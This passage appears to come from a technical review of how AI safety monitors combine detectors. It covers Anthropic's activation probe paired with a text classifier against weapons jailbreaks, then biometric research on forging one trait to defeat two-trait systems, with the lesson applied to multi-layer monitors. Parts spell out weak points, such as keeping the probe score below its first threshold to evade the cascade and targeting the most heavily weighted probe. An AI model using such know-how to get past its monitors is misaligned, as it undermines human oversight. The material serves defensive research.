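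Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to tokens that the probe already considers harmful. If z_t is the logit at token t, the weight of that token in training is

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A token with a logit of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a logit of −3. The probe can therefore give the shared opening a low score with very little penalty, even when the exchange later becomes harmful, but a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange is penalized heavily. The logits are averaged over 16 tokens so that one unusual token does not trigger a refusal. Probes trained with only the weighting or only the averaging let more attacks through than the probe trained with both, and a probe trained with neither did worst.

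The researchers kept this training method fixed and varied the number of layers the probe read in Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the probes on the roughly 7,000 stored exchanges, all from testers whose work was not in the training data, at their usual false positive rate of 0.1%. The attack success rate was about 1.4% against a probe that read all the layers, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

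This is the clearest evidence from a company's own safeguards that extra layers help on fixed attacks. Every probe had the same false positive rate, but the all-layer probe had many more weights. The researchers did not compare it with a single-layer probe of similar size, and a more flexible probe at the best layer might have closed some of the gap.

The 1.4% figure may also be too low, because an attack counts as stopped even if the probe flags it only after the model has written something useful. The test uses stored, static attacks, and an attacker who could try new wordings against this probe might do much better.

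### Pairing the probe with a separate classifier

A second kind of detector reduced the attack success rate further. Cunningham and colleagues trained two language models to classify the text of the exchange, a small one based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and an extra-small one about a third of that size. On the stored attacks, the all-layer probe did better than the extra-small classifier and almost as well as the small one. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which is a drawback because the monitor should not block chemists and biologists.

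The researchers then combined these detectors in pairs by taking a weighted average of their logits. The probe and the small classifier together missed far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though the extra-small classifier uses far more computation than the probe. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on the test exchanges, which makes every pair look somewhat better than it would on new data. Equal weights did nearly as well for the pairs that included the probe, so tuning the weights probably does not explain the result.

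When the researchers ranked the attacks by each detector's score, the probe and the small classifier agreed less than the two text classifiers did. An attack that the probe or the small classifier underrated was therefore more likely to get a high score from the other, which may explain why the probe was the better partner. All three detectors learned from similar data, so the difference probably comes from how they work, since the probe reads the guarded model's activations while the classifiers process the text itself.

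This is evidence for combining different kinds of detector, which is different from combining layers. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how closely probes at different layers agree. The benefit also does not depend on an all-layer probe. Kramár and colleagues paired a probe at one layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a language model that judged the prompt's text. The probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to the language model. The combination had a lower error rate than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

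### Live attacks on the whole system

Anthropic's production system runs the probe and the small classifier in sequence to save computation. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes it. If the score passes a first threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the small classifier scores the exchange too, and the system uses a weighted average of the two logits to decide whether to stop the answer. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, it flagged 0.05% of queries. The system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single classifier on every exchange.

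The small classifier never receives an exchange that the probe scores below the first threshold, so an attacker who keeps the probe's score below that threshold evades the whole system. Setting the threshold low makes this harder, and about one in 18 ordinary exchanges scores above it.

Anthropic offered outside testers up to $35,000 to find one way of asking that would get the system to give detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the testers found one such method, which took 30 hours to develop, and none that worked on all eight questions.

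The researchers had tested three earlier systems in a similar way:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

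The production system has the lowest rate, but that rate is very uncertain because testers found only one vulnerability. If the system had been as vulnerable as the two text classifiers in sequence, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, but testers refine the same idea over many attempts, which makes the rate even more uncertain.

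The systems also guarded different Claude models. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and gave testers sample questions with scoring guides. The results suggest only that the production system held up about as well as its predecessors, or better, while using much less computation.

The paid testers had only black-box access, and they found no attack that worked on every question against the two text classifiers in sequence. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the reward programme did find such attacks, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paid testers' failure to find one against the production system is therefore reassuring about ordinary attackers, but much less so about determined experts.

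The live test also cannot show how much the extra layers contributed. The production version differed from the previous system in its first stage, its way of combining scores and the model it guarded. Nobody had the same testers attack a version with a single-layer probe, and Cunningham and colleagues do not say which layers the production probe reads. They showed that extra layers help against stored attacks and, separately, that a system containing a probe withstood most live attacks.

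### Google's single-layer probes

In Google's published work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues used only one middle layer and got large gains by changing how the probe pools its readings across tokens. On a weighted measure of errors, a typical training run of a linear probe that averages over tokens scored 0.064, while a typical run of their best design scored 0.025.

The difference was greatest for harmful requests hidden in very long prompts, where averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens almost erases the signal from a few harmful sentences. The averaging probe missed 99.1% of these attacks. The researchers' chosen design, which takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, missed 3.0%. Such a large effect from how a probe handles tokens makes the FIBS comparison harder to interpret, because the joint probes there read more tokens as well as combining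 the layers differently.

The same single-layer probe did well against published jailbreaks, but it missed 42.5% of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as parts of stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, also missed 20.7% of these stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They did not test a probe that reads every layer, which they list as a limitation, so it is unclear whether one would have caught more of the stories.

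## How one forged trait can defeat a biometric system that checks two

Between 2008 and 2014, several groups tested how hard it is to fool biometric systems that check both a face and a fingerprint. They assumed an impostor had forged one of the two and worked out how often the system would let the impostor in. Forging one trait was often enough because of how the systems added up the evidence from both.

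### Matchers and score-level fusion

A system that checks faces and fingerprints enrols each user by storing a face image and a fingerprint under the user's name. Later, someone claims that name and presents a face and a finger to two sensors. Each trait has its own program, called a matcher, which compares it with the stored version and gives a higher score for a closer match, so the system produces two scores.

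Akhtar (2012), in *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Cagliari, lists five stages at which designers can combine the traits. They can merge the raw sensor readings, or join the measurements from each trait into one long list, much as some monitors join activations. They can also combine the matchers' scores, the rankings of the most likely people if the system must identify someone, or the final yes-or-no decisions. The early stages keep more information, but most designers combine scores because these are easy to obtain and use. The system then accepts anyone whose combined score reaches a threshold.

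The same arithmetic applies to biometric systems and monitors, although a forger tries to raise scores to get into the system and someone attacking a monitor tries to lower them to keep a request from being flagged.

### The belief that a forger must fake every trait

Designers had good reasons, unrelated to forgery, for combining traits. A dirty sensor or bad lighting can spoil one reading and leave the other intact. About 2% of people have fingerprints too worn or damaged to use, according to a NIST figure that Akhtar cites. Many experiments had also shown that systems that checked two traits made fewer mistakes than systems that checked one.

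This record encouraged the belief that a forger would have to fake every trait, which takes more effort than faking one and might deter some forgers. The belief came from intuition and from the systems' better accuracy against ordinary impostors, who present their own face and finger. Akhtar points out that no theory or experiment supported it.

An attacker can fool a biometric system that adds the match scores for two traits by forging only one, because a very high score on that trait can make up for a low score on the other. It would be reasonable to expect the attacker to need both forgeries if the system required each trait to match separately.

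Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2008), in *Fusão biométrica com lógica nebulosa*, warned that an easily forged trait could become a "weak link" when paired with a secure one. In their example, a system that checks the face and the iris might be vulnerable through the face even though the iris is hard to forge. Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju (2010), in *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system*, argued more generally that a system with more traits has more places to attack, and that an intruder may need to beat only some of those traits.

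### Likelihood-ratio fusion

Much of this research tested one rule in particular, likelihood-ratio fusion. It asks how much more probable the two scores would be if the person were genuine (G) than if the person were an impostor (I):

LR = p(s₁, s₂ | G) / p(s₁, s₂ | I)

Designers usually assume that the scores are independent within each group. Among genuine users, for example, a good face score must not make a good finger score any more likely. The probability of both scores is then the product of their separate probabilities, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

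log LR = log [p(s₁ | G) / p(s₁ | I)] + log [p(s₂ | G) / p(s₂ | I)]

Each trait contributes a log ratio, which is positive if its score looks genuine and negative if it looks like an impostor's. The system accepts the person if the sum exceeds a threshold.

If designers know the probabilities exactly, no other rule rejects fewer genuine users at the same false acceptance rate. Each pair of scores that the system accepts lets in some genuine users and some impostors, so a designer who can tolerate only a fixed share of impostors should start with the pairs that let in the most genuine users per impostor. These are the pairs with the highest likelihood ratio. The guarantee applies to impostors who present their own traits, but not to forgers, whose scores follow a different pattern.

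The rule becomes simple when scores follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose that impostors' scores average 0 and genuine users' scores average d, both with a standard deviation of 1. The log ratio for a score s is then

[s² − (s − d)²] / 2 = d·s − d²/2

The score's weight in the sum is d, the distance between the two averages, so a matcher gets more weight the better it separates genuine users from impostors.

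### A worked example

Suppose genuine users average 4 on the finger matcher and 2 on the face matcher, while impostors average 0 on both. All the standard deviations are 1. The finger matcher is the more accurate, and the two log ratios add up to

(4·s_finger − 8) + (2·s_face − 2) = 4·s_finger + 2·s_face − 10

The system accepts anyone for whom this sum exceeds 0. An average genuine user gets 16 + 4 − 10 = 10 and an average impostor gets −10. The sum has a standard deviation of √(4² + 2²), or about 4.47, so both averages are 2.24 standard deviations from the threshold. The system accepts 1.3% of ordinary impostors and rejects 1.3% of genuine users.

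Suppose an impostor forges the victim's finger perfectly, meaning that the forgery's scores follow the same bell curve as the real finger's, with an average of 4. The impostor's own face scores still average 0. The sum averages 16 + 0 − 10 = 6, well above the threshold, and the system accepts 91% of such impostors. If the impostor instead forges the face perfectly and uses their own finger, the sum averages 0 + 4 − 10 = −6, and the system accepts 9%.

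A system that checks only one trait would use just that trait's log ratio. The finger-only system accepts scores above 2, and the face-only system accepts scores above 1. Forging a trait that a system doesn't check has no effect on its result.

| System | Accepts ordinary impostors | Accepts a forged finger with the impostor's own face | Accepts a forged face with the impostor's own finger |
|---|---|---|---|
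| Finger and face | 1.3% | 91% | 9% |
| Finger only | 2.3% | 98% | 2.3% |
| Face only | 16% | 16% | 84% |

Adding a face check to the finger-only system nearly halves the share of ordinary impostors who get in. But an attacker with a forged finger still gets in 91% of the time, down from 98%. The face check also gives attackers who can forge only faces a somewhat better chance of getting in.

Adding a finger check to the face-only system has more mixed effects. It cuts the success rate of ordinary impostors from 16% to 1.3%, and that of people with forged faces from 84% to 9%. But it raises the success rate of people who can forge fingers but not faces from 16% to 91%.

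The comparison is not quite fair, because the three systems accept different shares of ordinary impostors. If the face-only system also had a false acceptance rate of 1.3%, a forged finger would succeed only 1.3% of the time, so the gap would be even wider. However, that system would reject 59% of genuine users, which is why a designer would want the finger matcher.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. If the combined system accepts only 0.1% of ordinary impostors, it still accepts 69% of forged fingers. To accept only 1% of forged fingers, it would have to reject about 92% of genuine users. A genuine user and someone with a perfectly forged finger differ only in their face scores, so the face score alone separates them best. Their average face scores are two standard deviations apart, but their average combined scores are only 0.9 standard deviations apart, because the finger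 score adds variation unrelated to which of them is genuine.

### Simulated forgeries on real match scores

Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, tested how much a perfect forgery of one trait would change a real system's scores. The false acceptance rate could rise sharply, whether the system combined scores by likelihood ratio or by weighted sum.

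A conference paper from later that year, *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica* (Ling, Rodrigues and Lee, 2009), gives figures for the same kind of test. Its system used public fingerprint software from NIST and an early face-recognition method called eigenfaces. One database had 1,000 fingerprint images from 100 users, and the other had 2,200 face images from 200. Because the databases contained different people, the researchers paired faces and fingerprints at random to create "virtual users". They fitted the fusion rules on 40 virtual users, tested them on another 60, and averaged the results over ten random pairings.

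The experiment simulated a forged face by combining an impostor's own fingerprint with a genuine image of the victim's face. The thresholds were set beforehand, using ordinary impostors and good-quality images, and stayed fixed during the attack. This is the right procedure because a working system uses one threshold all the time and cannot detect when someone is attacking it.

An impostor with a perfect forgery of the victim's face had a 42.99% chance of getting in when the system used likelihood-ratio fusion and a threshold that let in 0.1% of ordinary impostors. The weighted sum also did badly, even though the researchers had searched exhaustively for the best weights. Ling and colleagues note that likelihood-ratio fusion suffered most from the forged face, although it had been among the best rules under normal conditions and the best when some images were poor.

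Random pairing makes the face and finger scores independent, which suits the likelihood-ratio rule, but real people's scores may not be independent. The researchers therefore repeated the test on a set of match scores published by NIST, forging the face in one version and the fingerprint in the other. The two standard rules were again much more vulnerable than modified rules designed to account for forgery. Rodrigues and colleagues found in 2010 that false acceptances rose dramatically whichever of the two traits they forged. Akhtar describes experiments in which one forgery could be enough to beat even a system that checked the face, fingerprint and iris.

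### The Cagliari tests

In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2014), Battista Biggio, Giorgio Fumera and Fabio Roli made this kind of test part of a general method for assessing classifiers that face an adversary. Designers describe the attacker, then build test data that fit the description. In the biometric example, the forger is very poorly informed by the standards of attacks on monitors. The forger knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but doesn't know the fusion rule, its weights or the threshold, and gets no feedback from failed attempts.

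The researchers used the NIST scores, which cover 517 people. For each matcher, every person has one genuine score and 516 impostor scores, one from each of the others, so there are 266,772 impostor cases. Each pair of face and finger scores comes from the same person, so this test did not rely on random pairing. The researchers fitted the likelihood-ratio rule on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest. To simulate a forged finger, they replaced an impostor's finger score with the victim's own genuine score and left the face score unchanged.

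They chose a threshold that accepted 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of ordinary impostors, which they considered reasonable where security matters. At that threshold, a perfect forgery of the face would succeed 10% of the time and a perfect forgery of the finger about 70% of the time. At the same false acceptance rate, the worked example above gives a similar figure for the finger, 69%, but only 1.4% for the face. A forged face was therefore more likely to succeed against the real matchers than against the invented ones in the example.

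The researchers' conclusion that the combined system is no more secure than either of its matchers alone goes too far. A one-trait system accepts a perfect forgery as often as it accepts the genuine user, so a system that accepted 90% of its genuine users would also accept 90% of perfect forgeries. Compared with that, accepting 70% is a modest improvement and accepting 10% is a large one. The results do show that a forger doesn't have to fake both traits, and that the protection a second trait gives depends heavily on which trait the forger can fake.

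Hariri and Shokouhi (2011), in *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems*, tested three fusion rules (sum, product and Bayesian) against simulated forgeries of varying quality. They too found that the combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single matchers.

### Imperfect forgeries

All the rates for forged traits in the Brazilian and 2014 Cagliari experiments assume a perfect forgery, and few forgers could make one. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, a Cagliari paper from 2011, therefore simulated weaker forgeries as well. They described each forgery by a number α between 0 and 1, the "fake strength", and assumed that its scores follow a bell curve somewhere between the impostors' curve and the genuine users' curve:

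μ_F = α·μ_G + (1 − α)·μ_I

σ_F = α·σ_G + (1 − α)·σ_I

Here μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation. A forgery with α = 0 does no better than the impostor's own trait, and one with α = 1 is perfect. The researchers paired each of two face matchers with the left or right index finger to make four systems from the NIST data. They calculated the false acceptance rate for a range of forgery strengths, with thresholds that let in 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of ordinary impostors.

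Forging the finger was very effective in all four systems, even at low strengths. In one system, with the threshold set at 1%, more than half of the impostors got in once the forgery's strength passed 0.15. Forging the face raised the share of impostors who got in more gradually, but a strong enough forgery pushed it above 10% in every system. Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference to the face matchers' lower accuracy. Those matchers produced more overlap between the scores of genuine users and impostors, so they were worse at catching someone with a forged finger than the finger matchers were at catching someone with a forged face.

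In the worked example, a forged finger would need a strength of about 0.63 to succeed half the time, far more than 0.15. Real scores can be easier to exploit because genuine users' scores may vary much more than impostors' scores do. With unequal widths, the log ratio for one score is

log(σ_I / σ_G) + (s − μ_I)² / (2σ_I²) − (s − μ_G)² / (2σ_G²)

Suppose impostors average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and genuine users average 40 with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 0 contributes −10.3 to the sum. A score of 6 is only 15% of the way to the genuine average, but it contributes +9.9. Genuine users rarely score as low as 6, but ordinary impostors score that high far less often, so under the formula a 6 is about 20,000 times more likely to come from a genuine user. A forger therefore needs only a fake finger that scores slightly too high for an ordinary impostor, not a convincing copy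 of the victim's.

The figure of 0.15 should be treated with caution. Akhtar and colleagues calculated their rates from fitted bell curves, which treat scores far from the average as nearly impossible. If some real impostors get unusually high scores, a rule that allows for them will give less credit to a middling score. The researchers also deliberately fitted and tested the rule on the same data, so that only the forgery could cause a change. Nobody can measure α on a real forgery, and they warn that a strength of 0.15 for a finger is not comparable with 0.15 for a face. The result shows that a forgery far from perfect can work, but only tests with physical forgeries can show how good it has to be.

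### Which trait is the weakest

The damage a forgery does depends on how far it raises the trait's score and how much weight the fusion rule gives that score. In the worked example, a perfect forgery of the finger raises the finger score by 4 on average, and that score has a weight of 4, so the sum goes up by 16. A perfect forgery of the face raises the sum by 2 × 2 = 4. An average impostor starts at −10 and needs just over 10 points to get in, which a forged finger provides but a forged face does not.

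In this simple case, the gain from a perfect forgery is d², the square of the distance between genuine users and impostors. Forging a trait that separates them twice as well gives the forger four times the gain. The least accurate trait is therefore not the weak point, because it has little influence on the decision and forging it achieves little.

The weakest trait is the one whose forgery gives the most influence for its cost. Suppose a forged face costs $100 and a forged finger costs $500, and each impostor makes one attempt. A forged face works 9% of the time, so a gang would spend about $1,100 on forged faces for every impostor who got in, compared with about $550 on forged fingers. The finger is therefore the weakest trait, even though it is more accurate and costs five times as much to forge. The face would be the better choice only if forging it cost less than about a tenth as much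 as forging the finger.

Accuracy tests do not measure how hard each trait is to forge. For their modified rule, Ling and colleagues set this difficulty by hand on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing 0.3 for the face and 0.7 for the fingerprint. In an undated poster, *Assessment of Biometric Robustness Against Spoof Attacks*, Rodrigues and Govindaraju acknowledge that such ratings had been subjective and propose a method that takes into account how long a forgery takes to make. Even a rough estimate could change a designer's choice of traits. In the worked example, an accurate finger matcher is a poor addition to a face-only system if the likely attackers can forge fingerprints easily but not faces. A test with ordinary impostors would not reveal this, because false acceptances would fall from 16% to 1.3%.

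The same problem can arise in a monitor that adds log ratios from probes at several layers. The probe with the best results on stored attacks has the largest weight, so an attacker gains the most by fooling it.

Checking many traits of similar accuracy would reduce the problem. Suppose every trait separates genuine users from impostors by 3 standard deviations, the scores are independent, and the threshold always lets in 1% of ordinary impostors. A perfect forgery of one trait then succeeds 75% of the time if the system checks only that trait, 42% if it checks two, 20% if it checks four and 6% if it checks sixteen. These gains depend on the forger being able to change only one score.

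## Tests with real forgeries and attempts to repair the fusion rule

The highest success rates for forged traits come from simulations that assume the forgery matches as well as the real trait. Researchers at the University of Cagliari tested that assumption with physical forgeries, first in a conference paper by Biggio, Akthar and colleagues (2011). Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) confirmed in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* that one forged trait could still defeat a system that checks two. They also found that assuming perfect forgeries can be too pessimistic.

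### Forged fingers and photographed faces

Akhtar gives detailed figures for these tests. The researchers made fake fingers by pressing real ones into a plasticine-like mould, with their owners' cooperation, and casting copies in silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate. They faked faces by showing the camera a photo of the victim, either printed or on a laptop screen. Some of the on-screen photos were the researchers' own test images, which are close to ideal for an attacker. Others were personal photos from 25 volunteers, which are more like what an attacker might find on a social network.

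The researchers made virtual users by random pairing, fitted each fusion rule on 40% of them, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table shows how often likelihood-ratio fusion accepted an impostor who forged one trait when the threshold was set to accept 1% of ordinary impostors.

| Forged trait | Real forgery accepted | Simulated perfect forgery accepted |
|---|---|---|
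| Face: test image on a laptop screen | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Face: personal photo | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Finger: latex | 64.9% | 95.2% |
| Finger: silicone | 21.3% | 96.8% |

The simulation overstated the success of silicone fingers by a factor of more than four. The latex copies closely resembled the originals, while the silicone ones had visible flaws. But even the silicone fingers succeeded about 20 times as often as ordinary impostors. A stricter threshold helped more against silicone than against latex. When the system accepted only 0.1% of ordinary impostors, it accepted 10% of silicone fingers and 56% of latex ones. An attacker without the victim's cooperation would probably make worse copies, so these figures may also be too high for many real attacks.

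### Modelling forgeries of different quality

Making a large set of forgeries for every new system is slow, and the set may not include the materials that attackers use next. Biggio and colleagues therefore built a statistical model from the forgeries they already had. It creates a forged score by mixing a random genuine score with a random impostor score:

s_F = α·s_G + (1 − α)·s_I

α is again the strength of the forgery, from 0 to 1. The group's 2012 model used the same α for all forgeries of a given kind. In the newer model, α varies between attempts, following a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. This fits fake fingers better, because most score only slightly better than an impostor's own finger while a few score very well.

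The researchers fitted the average and spread of α to each data set and found three groups of forgeries for each trait.

| Forgery | Average α | Share of attempts with α above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finger: alginate, or silicone from a 2009 data set | 0.08 | 0.3% |
| Finger: gelatin | 0.23 | 12% |
| Finger: latex, or silicone from a 2011 data set | 0.40 | 36% |
| Face: personal photo or 3D mask | 0.38 | 0.01% |
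| Face: printed photo | 0.78 | 90% |
| Face: test image on a laptop screen | 0.91 | 99% |

Forgeries made in the same way had similar values across different sensors, matchers and groups of users. A designer can therefore simulate latex fingers on a new system using only the scores of its genuine users and ordinary impostors.

These α values do not measure a forger's chance of success. The silicone fingers in Akhtar's test came from the weakest group of forgeries, with an average α of 0.08, yet the system accepted 21% of them. As in the research group's earlier simulations, moving a forgery's scores slightly towards the genuine scores can be enough to fool the system.

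Biggio and colleagues then tested the model on newer forgeries that they had not used to build it. The success rates almost always fell within the predicted range, but this test is fairly easy to pass because the range runs from nearly useless forgeries to nearly perfect ones. The model is more useful for comparing fusion rules, since a rule that does well against perfect forgeries may do badly against mediocre ones.

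### Giving less credit to traits that are easy to forge

The rule that Rodrigues and colleagues proposed in 2009 changes what the system means by an impostor. Standard likelihood-ratio fusion compares genuine users only with people who present their own traits. The modified rule assumes that some impostors have successfully forged the face, the finger or both, and that such a forgery scores exactly like the real trait. If R_face and R_finger are the likelihood ratios of the two scores, the combined ratio R is given by

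1/R = π₀/(R_face·R_finger) + π_face/R_finger + π_finger/R_face + π_both

Here π_face is the assumed share of impostors who have successfully forged only the face, π_finger the share who have forged only the fingerprint, π_both the share who have forged both, and π₀ the share who have forged neither. If π₀ is 1, the formula reduces to the standard rule, which multiplies the two ratios.

The extra terms limit how much one excellent score can raise R. Rodrigues and colleagues assumed that 1% of impostors attempt a forgery, and that an attempt fails 30% of the time for a face and 70% of the time for a finger. This makes π_face about 0.4% and π_finger about 0.13%. The face score can therefore raise R to at most 252 times R_finger, and the finger score can raise it to at most 769 times R_face. The limit is lower for the face because the researchers judged it easier to forge. Designers have to guess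 the attempt and failure rates because ordinary training data contain no forgeries.

The modified rule had done well against simulated perfect forgeries, but Akhtar found no such advantage against real ones. With thresholds that let in 1% of ordinary impostors, it accepted 21.3% of silicone fingers, the same as the standard rule. At 0.1%, it accepted 9.6%, compared with 10.0% for the standard rule, but it rejected 8.3% of genuine users, compared with 4.6%. Akhtar calls the modified rule significantly worse than the standard ones. That overstates the difference, because most of the results are nearly tied and the 8.3% figure varied widely between runs. The modified rule's limits on each trait's credit are probably too loose to matter except at strict thresholds.

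Biggio and colleagues tested much tighter limits. They assumed that a quarter of impostors forge the face and a quarter forge the finger, so R could be at most four times either trait's own ratio. They set every rule's threshold to reject 2% of genuine users and tested the rules on the newer forgeries.

| Fusion rule | Forged fingers accepted | Forged faces accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Product of scores | 23.4% | 4.9% |
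| Weighted sum | 25.8% | 13.2% |
| Standard likelihood ratio | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Likelihood ratio, modified for perfect forgeries | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Likelihood ratio, modified for imperfect forgeries | 31.9% | 3.3% |
| Classifier trained on simulated imperfect forgeries | 17.9% | 19.1% |
| Minimum of scores | 53.5% | 9.3% |

Adjusting the likelihood-ratio rule for perfect forgeries made it worse against real forgeries. Adjusting it for the strongest forgeries in the researchers' own model improved its results against forged fingers and hardly changed them against forged faces. The rates for fingers had standard deviations of 12 to 28 percentage points across runs, so their exact order is uncertain.

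The earlier example with invented scores shows how a rule can be better against perfect forgeries and worse against mediocre ones. When the limits on credit are tight, the modified rule comes close to requiring each trait to match separately. Suppose a system does require this, with a finger score above 1.67 and a face score above −0.33, so that it rejects 2% of genuine users. It accepts 62% of impostors with a perfectly forged finger, compared with 88% for the standard likelihood-ratio rule at the same rejection rate. If the forgery has half strength, with an average finger score of 2, the system with separate thresholds accepts 39% and the standard rule accepts 26%. The separate thresholds have to be low to avoid rejecting genuine users, so a mediocre forgery can pass. Under the standard rule, an impostor with a mediocre finger score also needs a good face score, which their own face rarely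 gets.

The minimum rule in the table also requires every trait to match, and it did worst against fake fingers. It let in 3.8% of ordinary impostors, while no other rule let in more than 0.4%. One handicap was that it used the same threshold for both traits. The equivalent for a monitor is the maximum rule. Forcing an attacker to beat every detector therefore does not guarantee better security when the system must meet a fixed limit on errors against honest users.

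The classifier in the table is a support vector machine, which learns a curved boundary between accepted and rejected pairs of scores. The researchers had predicted from simulations that it would do best overall. It accepted the fewest forged fingers but far more forged faces than most of the other rules, and its acceptance rate for forged faces varied greatly between runs. The product rule, which multiplies the scores, had the lowest average acceptance rate across ordinary impostors and both kinds of forgery. Biggio and colleagues point out that this rule happened to draw a tight boundary around the genuine users in these data, which it may not do elsewhere.

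### Adding a liveness score

Designers can also add a liveness detector, which looks for signs that a trait is forged, such as missing detail in a cast finger or the flatness of a photo. *Secure Multibiometric Systems* (2010), a doctoral thesis, combined signs of perspiration with the shape of the print to detect fake fingers. Adding this detector to the fusion rule made the combined system robust when attackers had forged some of the traits.

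Wild, Radu and colleagues (2016), in *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks*, tested a system that checks four fingers and a face. Each of the five samples gets a match score and a liveness score, which are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The system finds the geometric median, the location with the smallest total distance to the five points. It discards any point more than three standard deviations from the median, averages the rest, and uses logistic regression to turn the average into a decision. A forged sample may stand out because its scores differ from those of the other samples.

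The researchers compared this median filter with two rules that used only match scores, the sum rule and the ordinary median. They tested the rules on 85 virtual users, forging from none to all five of the traits. The table gives equal error rates. A rate of 2% means that, at some threshold, the system accepts 2% of impostors and rejects 2% of genuine users.

| Traits forged | Sum | Median | Median filter with liveness |
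|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.42% | 0.47% |
| 1 | 2.32% | 0.87% | 0.81% |
| 2 | 5.71% | 1.20% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 7.52% | 3.91% | 1.39% |
| 4 | 10.38% | 6.74% | 1.71% |
| 5 | 12.24% | 10.03% | 1.81% |

When the attacker has forged only one or two traits, the ordinary median does almost as well as the filter. At least three of the five scores are still genuine, so the middle one cannot be far from them. Liveness matters much more once the attacker has forged three or more. When no traits are forged, both methods make slightly more errors than the sum rule.

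An equal error rate makes the defences look better than they would be in use, because its threshold changes with the number of forged traits. An operator has to choose one threshold without knowing whether the system is under attack. Wild and colleagues also trained the fingerprint detector on left hands and tested it on right hands from the same database, so the test gives little evidence of how the detector would perform on unfamiliar materials.

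The fingerprint and face detectors were only 84% and 85% accurate, which makes them risky to rely on alone. When the researchers rejected anyone with at least one suspicious sample, the equal error rate rose to about 22%. False alarms add up across the five samples, as they do across layers when a monitor uses the maximum rule. Combining liveness with the match scores avoids most of this increase, because one doubtful sample is no longer enough to reject someone.

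In a later Cagliari thesis, Micheletto notes that researchers have mostly tested fingerprint forgery detectors in isolation, and that little is known about how well they work inside verification systems.

### Checking traits in sequence

A system can save time by asking for one trait first. It typically accepts a very high score, rejects a very low one, and asks for a second trait only if the score falls in between. Most genuine users then present only one trait, but an attacker with a good forgery of that trait may also be accepted.

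The system in the earlier example could check the finger first and immediately accept any score that only 0.1% of ordinary impostors reach. A perfectly forged finger would then get in at this step 82% of the time, compared with 69% when the system always checks both traits and lets in 0.1% of ordinary impostors. Designers could prevent acceptance on the finger alone by letting the first check only reject people, but every genuine user would then have to present both traits.

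The Cagliari group used real forgeries to compare sequential and parallel checking in *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric system under spoofing attacks*. A single forged trait threatened both, but the researchers concluded that sequential checking could offer a good balance of accuracy, speed and robustness. That does not mean sequential checking is harder to fool, because the conclusion also takes its speed into account.

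### Accepting any subset of traits

Some systems let users choose which traits to present, which helps people with an injured hand or a covered face. In *Flexibility Has a Price*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice weakens security. Their main data set combined faces, irises and hands for 109 virtual users. With three traits, a user can present any of seven combinations: a single trait, one of three pairs, or all three together. The researchers set a separate threshold for each combination, aiming to let in about 1% of impostors.

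The weakest of the seven accepted 1.21% of impostors, but 4.42% could get past at least one of them. Most of the increase came from the single traits, which accepted almost entirely different impostors and together accepted 3.31%. Independence between traits strengthens a system that requires all of them but weakens one that accepts any of them.

Impostors can also improve their chances by trying a different subset after each failure. An impostor who presented only a face succeeded 1.03% of the time, and trying again with the same sample would not help. One who switched subsets succeeded 2.1% of the time within two attempts, 3.3% within three and 4.4% within seven. On a second data set, with the faces and voices of 43 people, the measured risk rose only from 1.68% to 2.52%, and the sample was too small to be sure of any increase.

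All the impostors in this study presented their own traits. A forger could gain much more, because someone with a fake finger has the same chance against a system that accepts a finger alone as against a fingerprint-only system.

Likelihood-ratio fusion can create the same weakness if it counts a missing trait as zero. Wang and colleagues describe an attack that Murakami and colleagues identified, the "modality selection attack", in which an impostor presents only the traits with positive log ratios. In the earlier example, an impostor with a perfectly forged finger could raise their success rate from 91% to 98% by not presenting a face.

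To limit the risk, Wang and colleagues choose the permitted subsets, the thresholds and the number of attempts together. Their procedure scores every subset on the same samples, estimates the chance that an impostor gets in by any route, and tightens the thresholds until that chance is acceptably low. It also requires a minimum acceptance rate for genuine users who can present only some traits. It may find no policy that meets both requirements.

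### When a second trait raises the forger's cost

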